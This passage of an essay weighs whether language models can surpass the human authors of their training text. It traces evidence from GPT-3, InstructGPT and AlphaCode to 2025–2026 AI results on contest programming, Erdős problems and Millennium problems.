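$$P(\text{correct proof})=P(\text{genuine page}\mid\text{prompt})\times P(\text{the model can write one})$$

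| Prompt | The model can't find a proof | It finds one in 1% of attempts | It finds one in half of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading alone | 0% | 0.001% | 0.05% |
| Heading with convincing details | 0% | 0.9% | 45% |

The heading therefore helps only if the model has a latent ability to prove the hypothesis. Without that ability, even the most convincing prompt will at best produce a more convincing fake proof. This condition is stricter than the priming limit, which concerned only whether the words could specify the task.

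*Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes a request of this kind, in which a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version of Claude, the company's language model, to take "a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis says that the zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, apart from a family that mathematicians already understand. Claude failed to prove it, but made progress on the neighbouring problem of showing how many of the other zeros lie on the line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. The mathematician James Maynard, quoted in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, thought the result seemed to supply the "new real idea" that the problem needed, but saw no path from there to the hypothesis.

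The human help was little more than encouragement. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that staff told Claude to "believe in yourself" after a first run failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar success with the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem more than 50 years old. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* attributes this to telling the model not to give up.

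These stories fit the idea that a prompt can bring out an ability that a first attempt doesn't show, but neither was a controlled comparison, and a second run might have succeeded without the encouragement. The staff also asked for persistence rather than the work of an imaginary genius. Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 copies of itself vet its approaches, which is more patience than most mathematicians would have with a problem they regard as hopeless. Traits like persistence should extrapolate well. But Claude worked as an agent directing other agents rather than just continuing a page, so we can't infer from its result what a base model would write under the heading.

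### Sutskever in 2025

Sutskever's 2023 answer relied on networks generalising well beyond their training text. Patel interviewed him again in November 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever*), when he was leading a company called SSI. Sutskever now said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this very fundamental.

Sutskever was trying to explain why models did so well on hard tests but had less economic effect than their scores suggested. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, and then, when told about the second, bring back the first. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel thought the second student would probably have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He thought models were like the first student,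 but to an even greater degree.

He considered whether evolution explains the difference. It may have prepared people to see and move, but mathematics and programming are too recent for that, and people still learn them well from little practice. He concluded that people probably have a better way of learning. He also said that text for next-token prediction would run out and that he didn't believe a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

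This was less of a reversal than it sounds, because in 2022 he had already said that people know their subjects more deeply than GPT-3 and probably learn new things faster, and he had wondered how scaling would affect the gap. By 2025 he evidently thought it hadn't closed. Many of his 2025 examples also concerned models with further training, which he suggested might itself make them too narrow.

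He did not adopt the imitation ceiling either. He still expected superintelligence, and thought that people's ability to learn proves that a better method exists. But poor generalisation weakens his 2023 reply to Patel. A network that struggles to apply skills from programming contests to ordinary programming is less likely to work out correctly how someone cleverer than every author it has read would think. It could still surpass those authors in fields where it gets enough practice, but that would be a result of the practice rather than the extrapolation he had relied on.

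## Text prediction alone, or followed by further training

People in 2020–2022 often left open whether the imitation ceiling applied to models that had received further training, such as the practice that helps a model surpass the people who wrote its training text. The narrow claim is that a base model can't become more capable than those people, and the broad claim is that no language model can, whatever training comes afterwards. The best results of 2025 and 2026 come from systems with further training, so they test the broad claim and provide much less evidence about the narrow one.

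### The limits that GPT-3's developers expected

Brown and colleagues wrote in the limitations section of the GPT-3 paper, published in May 2020, that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits", and that GPT-3 might already be running into those limits. In self-supervised training, the text supplies its own answers, so nobody has to label it. They gave three reasons for their forecast.

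One was that the loss gives every token equal weight, regardless of its importance. Suppose a medical note has 1,000 tokens, one of which is a drug dose. A model that raises its probability for the correct dose from 50% to 99% lowers its loss by 0.68. It would lower its loss more, by about 1.0, if it made each of the other 999 tokens a tenth of a percent more probable than before, even though this would make no difference to patients.

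Brown and colleagues also thought that a useful system, such as a virtual assistant, should take actions towards a goal. A base model can write what a person booking a flight would write, but its loss doesn't depend on whether the flight gets booked. Finally, GPT-3 hadn't been trained on video or interaction with the physical world, so it lacked a lot of context. To address these problems, they suggested learning the objective from people, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and adding other kinds of data such as images.

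None of this implies that the limit is at human level. A model that uses its capacity to predict commas might stop improving far below that level, but with enough text and computing power, it might get doses right more often than doctors before it stops. The forecast is hard to test because developers went on to adopt all three remedies, and their strongest systems no longer rely on prediction alone.

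### InstructGPT and the reactions to it

OpenAI had tried two of the remedies by early 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of 40 contractors. First, the contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. Next, the contractors ranked several of the models' answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used about 33,000 prompts to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer the contractors would prefer. Finally, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to score higher. This last step used no new human labels.

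The cross-entropy argument applies to the first step, which is still imitation, but not to the last, where an answer that no contractor would have written can score higher than any the contractors wrote.

The contractors preferred the full-sized InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had solved examples in its prompt. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On TruthfulQA, the test built around popular misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The models had the same architecture, so these differences mostly reflect the further training. The contractors compared the models with each other, so their preferences don't show whether either model could outdo a person.

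Finnveden had suggested in December 2020 that reinforcement learning could bring out latent superhuman ability. frontier64 read about InstructGPT only after a commenter mentioned it, and expected less from it. OpenAI had said that the process in a sense "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach with prompts. frontier64 took this as confirmation that the additions only exploit the predictor, while "what the big compute is optimizing for remains the same". The later remark about methods that "plateau at the level of human ability" is therefore a broad claim, since frontier64 knew about further training and still expected the plateau.

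frontier64 was right about the proportions. InstructGPT's three datasets had about 77,000 prompts between them, and GPT-3 had trained on 300 billion tokens. But the argument needs the further assumption that whatever is locked inside the predictor is at human level or below, which was the point in dispute.

By October 2022 some people were drawing the distinction explicitly. The commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* who expected some limits for "GPT-8" was making the narrow claim, about a model trained without reinforcement learning or "amplification steps". Amplification means spending extra computation to improve on a model's own answers and then training on the result, much as AlphaGo Zero did with search. Another commenter thought that a system trained with human feedback could be "potentially much stronger" than a human, but that the intelligence of the feedback process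 would limit its ability to improve.

### How feedback sets a limit

The two halves of that last comment fit together, because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. Suppose that a model solves a hard problem in 1% of its attempts. A judge accepts every correct answer but also accepts a share *f* of the wrong ones, and training leaves the model producing only the accepted answers, in the same proportions as before. Its chance of being right is then

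$$P(\text{right})=\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99f}$$

| Share of wrong answers the judge accepts | Model's chance of being right after training |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| None | 100% |

A model trained on the answers a judge accepts can surpass that judge, because the judge might never have solved the problem alone. But the training also keeps wrong answers that fool the judge. If the same answers fool the judge every time, further rounds of the same training won't remove them, and a model whose judge accepts 1% of wrong answers stays at 50% accuracy. Even a perfect judge doesn't help if the model never gets the problem right, because there is nothing to accept.

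In programming and mathematics, a machine can often judge the answers. A sound proof checker, for example, accepts no invalid proofs, so it belongs in the last row of the table. The limit the commenter described still exists in such cases, but human intelligence no longer sets it. This is probably a large part of why the strongest evidence against the broad claim comes from these two fields.

### Contest programming

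In February 2022 DeepMind announced AlphaCode, a system that writes programs to solve contest problems. Across ten recent contests on the website Codeforces, it ranked on average in about the top 54% of competitors, close to the median. DeepMind had trained it to predict code from GitHub and then fine-tuned it mainly on people's solutions to contest problems.

AlphaCode's median rank does not support the average-author version of the claim, because AlphaCode did not write programs like the median contestant. It generated up to a million programs for a problem, ran them on the examples in the problem statement, discarded the great majority that failed, and submitted at most ten of the rest. No human contestant works like that, and a single AlphaCode program picked at random would have done far worse. The rank came from combining a model trained to imitate human code with automatic testing,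 and there was no reason that combination could not rank above the median.

In September 2025, OpenAI gave a group of its models, including GPT-5, the problems from the world finals of the ICPC, the leading programming contest for university teams. The models solved all 12 within the usual five hours, while the best human team solved 11. The ICPC isn't directly comparable to Codeforces, but its finalists are much stronger than typical Codeforces users, so the improvement was larger than a move from the median to first place suggests. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train these models to reason.

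The plateau frontier64 expected didn't happen for this kind of work. The models beat the best people only narrowly, though, and the conditions weren't equal. Each team of three students shares one computer at the ICPC, while OpenAI could run many copies of its models at once. The result also doesn't test the knowledge version of the claim, because the people who set the problems already knew the answers.

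### Open problems

A problem can test the knowledge version only if no text contains its solution, which is hard to establish. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, questions posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found papers that already solved them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Retrieving forgotten papers is useful, but it is consistent with the knowledge version.

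Bloom later helped build a better test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a collection of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, chosen for difficulty and interest. An AI has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AIs one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, solved two of the 68 (3%), and the other four AIs solved none.

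Two proofs is a small number, but if the broad form of the knowledge version were true, there should be none. Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the list in advance and reported the failures, so nobody could have picked out a lucky success afterwards. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, adds that as of the end of October, all the tested models with published training-text cutoffs had cutoffs earlier than any known solution. A defender could answer that the two proofs may only rearrange known ideas, and Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a famous problem can be solved by a small tweak that everyone missed. But that defence changes the claim from "cannot discover what nobody has written down" to "cannot have a significant new idea", which is much harder to test.

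Their paper also gives reason to be cautious about larger counts. In May, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reported that an AI agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars each. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine formal statements covered seven problems, four of which were unambiguously resolved. Some of the others were variants or parts of a problem that remains open.

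By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures. Many of the solutions came from 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October. An unreleased model wrote the manuscripts, which were grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results followed one fixed procedure and used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

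Only the manuscripts whose main results have been formally proved should count towards the score. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean, or roughly 156 if each family has one main result. The rest are claims that people still have to check. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification.

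A formal proof shows only that the formal statement is true. Someone still has to confirm that the statement matches the problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted about ten earlier OpenAI results. The accompanying paper can also differ from the formal proof. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid motion. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a study led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the formal proof, written in Lean, doesn't correspond to the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem.

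OpenAI's next result on a Millennium problem shows another way of going beyond what people have written. In October it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. On 10 November a committee of five physicists said it was satisfied, having checked that the Lean proof addressed the right question. The second half of the problem, about the masses of the particles, is still open. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who co-wrote the official problem statement, said that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". If he's right, the model supplied more work of a kind that one person had already shown how to do, which is closer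 to Aaronson's fast copies of Einstein than to a mind beyond Einstein's.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Someone in the October 2022 thread also suggested that a heading announcing a verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis might get GPT-N to write one. A proof did come on 20 November 2026, though not in that way, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released 17 million lines of Lean that he had produced with Claude. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard formal statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted every step.

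Nobody yet understands the whole argument. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Alpöge's attempts to get Claude to write a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. The hypothesis is another of the Millennium problems, and the prize rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

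This is by far the most famous of the results, but Astra's two Erdős problems are better evidence of what a model can do without people. Alpöge's expertise was a major part of the repeated attempts to get closer to the proof, although he says Claude far outpaced him near the end. By contrast, Quanta Magazine reports that almost all of OpenAI's October results came from a simple prompt.

There may also be a human proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are reviewing a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI and had shared it with colleagues months earlier. If the draft is correct, a person was able to prove the hypothesis unaided, so Claude's proof can't show that a model has surpassed the best human mathematician. Claude's proof would still count against the knowledge version, unless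 Claude had somehow learned from the draft.

### Why these results don't test the narrow claim

Anyone who said in 2022 that language models could never produce a new theorem was wrong, but the claim could still be true of models trained only on text prediction, because every system in these results had something more. In the Erdős test, Astra had Lean and several other mathematics programs, could hand parts of the work to subagents, and could search 476,000 mathematics papers. Lean's error messages alone give the model information that no human author supplied, namely which of its ideas fail.

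The May paper on proof search also tested a basic agent that just alternated between writing a proof and checking it in Lean. This agent reproduced the successes on the Erdős problems, although it cost more on the hardest ones. So elaborate tools weren't essential, but even the simplest setup included the checker.

The direct evidence about base models is older and more modest. The GPT-3 paper reports that people could tell its news articles of about 500 words from human ones only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The base model therefore matched people at a short and forgiving kind of writing. In the chess experiments, models trained to imitate weaker players outplayed them, but neither result comes close to solving an open problem.

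A comparison from 2025 bears on the idea that further training only unlocks what is already there. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University gave mathematics and programming problems to base models, and to the same models after reinforcement learning on checked answers. With one attempt per problem, the models with further training did better. With a few hundred attempts, the base models solved more of the problems. This can happen because rare successes add up. A base model that solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts will solve it at least once in 256 attempts with probability

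$$1-(1-0.005)^{256}\approx 72\%$$

Further training may make the model solve one such problem reliably and stop solving another. On that evidence, OpenAI's word "unlocks" was apt, and base models have more ability than their first answers suggest. But these problems had known answers, some of which a model can guess in hundreds of attempts, and the reinforcement learning was modest by the standards of 2026. Longer training might add abilities that the base model lacks.

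Newer base models are also becoming less useful as evidence. Since 2022 the web has filled with text written by models that have had further training, and now includes checked proofs that no person wrote. A base model that learns from this text is imitating machines as well as people, which raises the same problem as GPT-N learning from Stockfish's games.

A fair test would therefore start with a base model trained on text from before late 2022, or on later text with machine writing removed. Testers could give the model the Erdős conjectures, with a few solved examples to show the format, and set no limit on the length of its reasoning. They would then repeat the test on the same network after further training, and run both versions with and without a checker.

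| | No feedback during the attempt | Lean's feedback during the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Prediction alone | Prediction with a checker |
| Same network after further training | What the training adds | Closest to the systems of 2026 |

One correct proof in the top left cell would refute the narrow knowledge version. A failure would be weaker evidence, because human text leaves out most false starts and the model might never have learned to search for a proof.

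Developers might also find that the base model succeeds only when they let it write a million proofs and have Lean pick out a valid one at the end. It would be tempting to give the checker the credit. But choosing one item from a million supplies at most

$$\log_2 1{,}000{,}000\approx 20\text{ bits}$$

of information, and a proof thousands of tokens long usually contains far more than that. Most of the proof would still have come from a model that had only learned to predict what people write.
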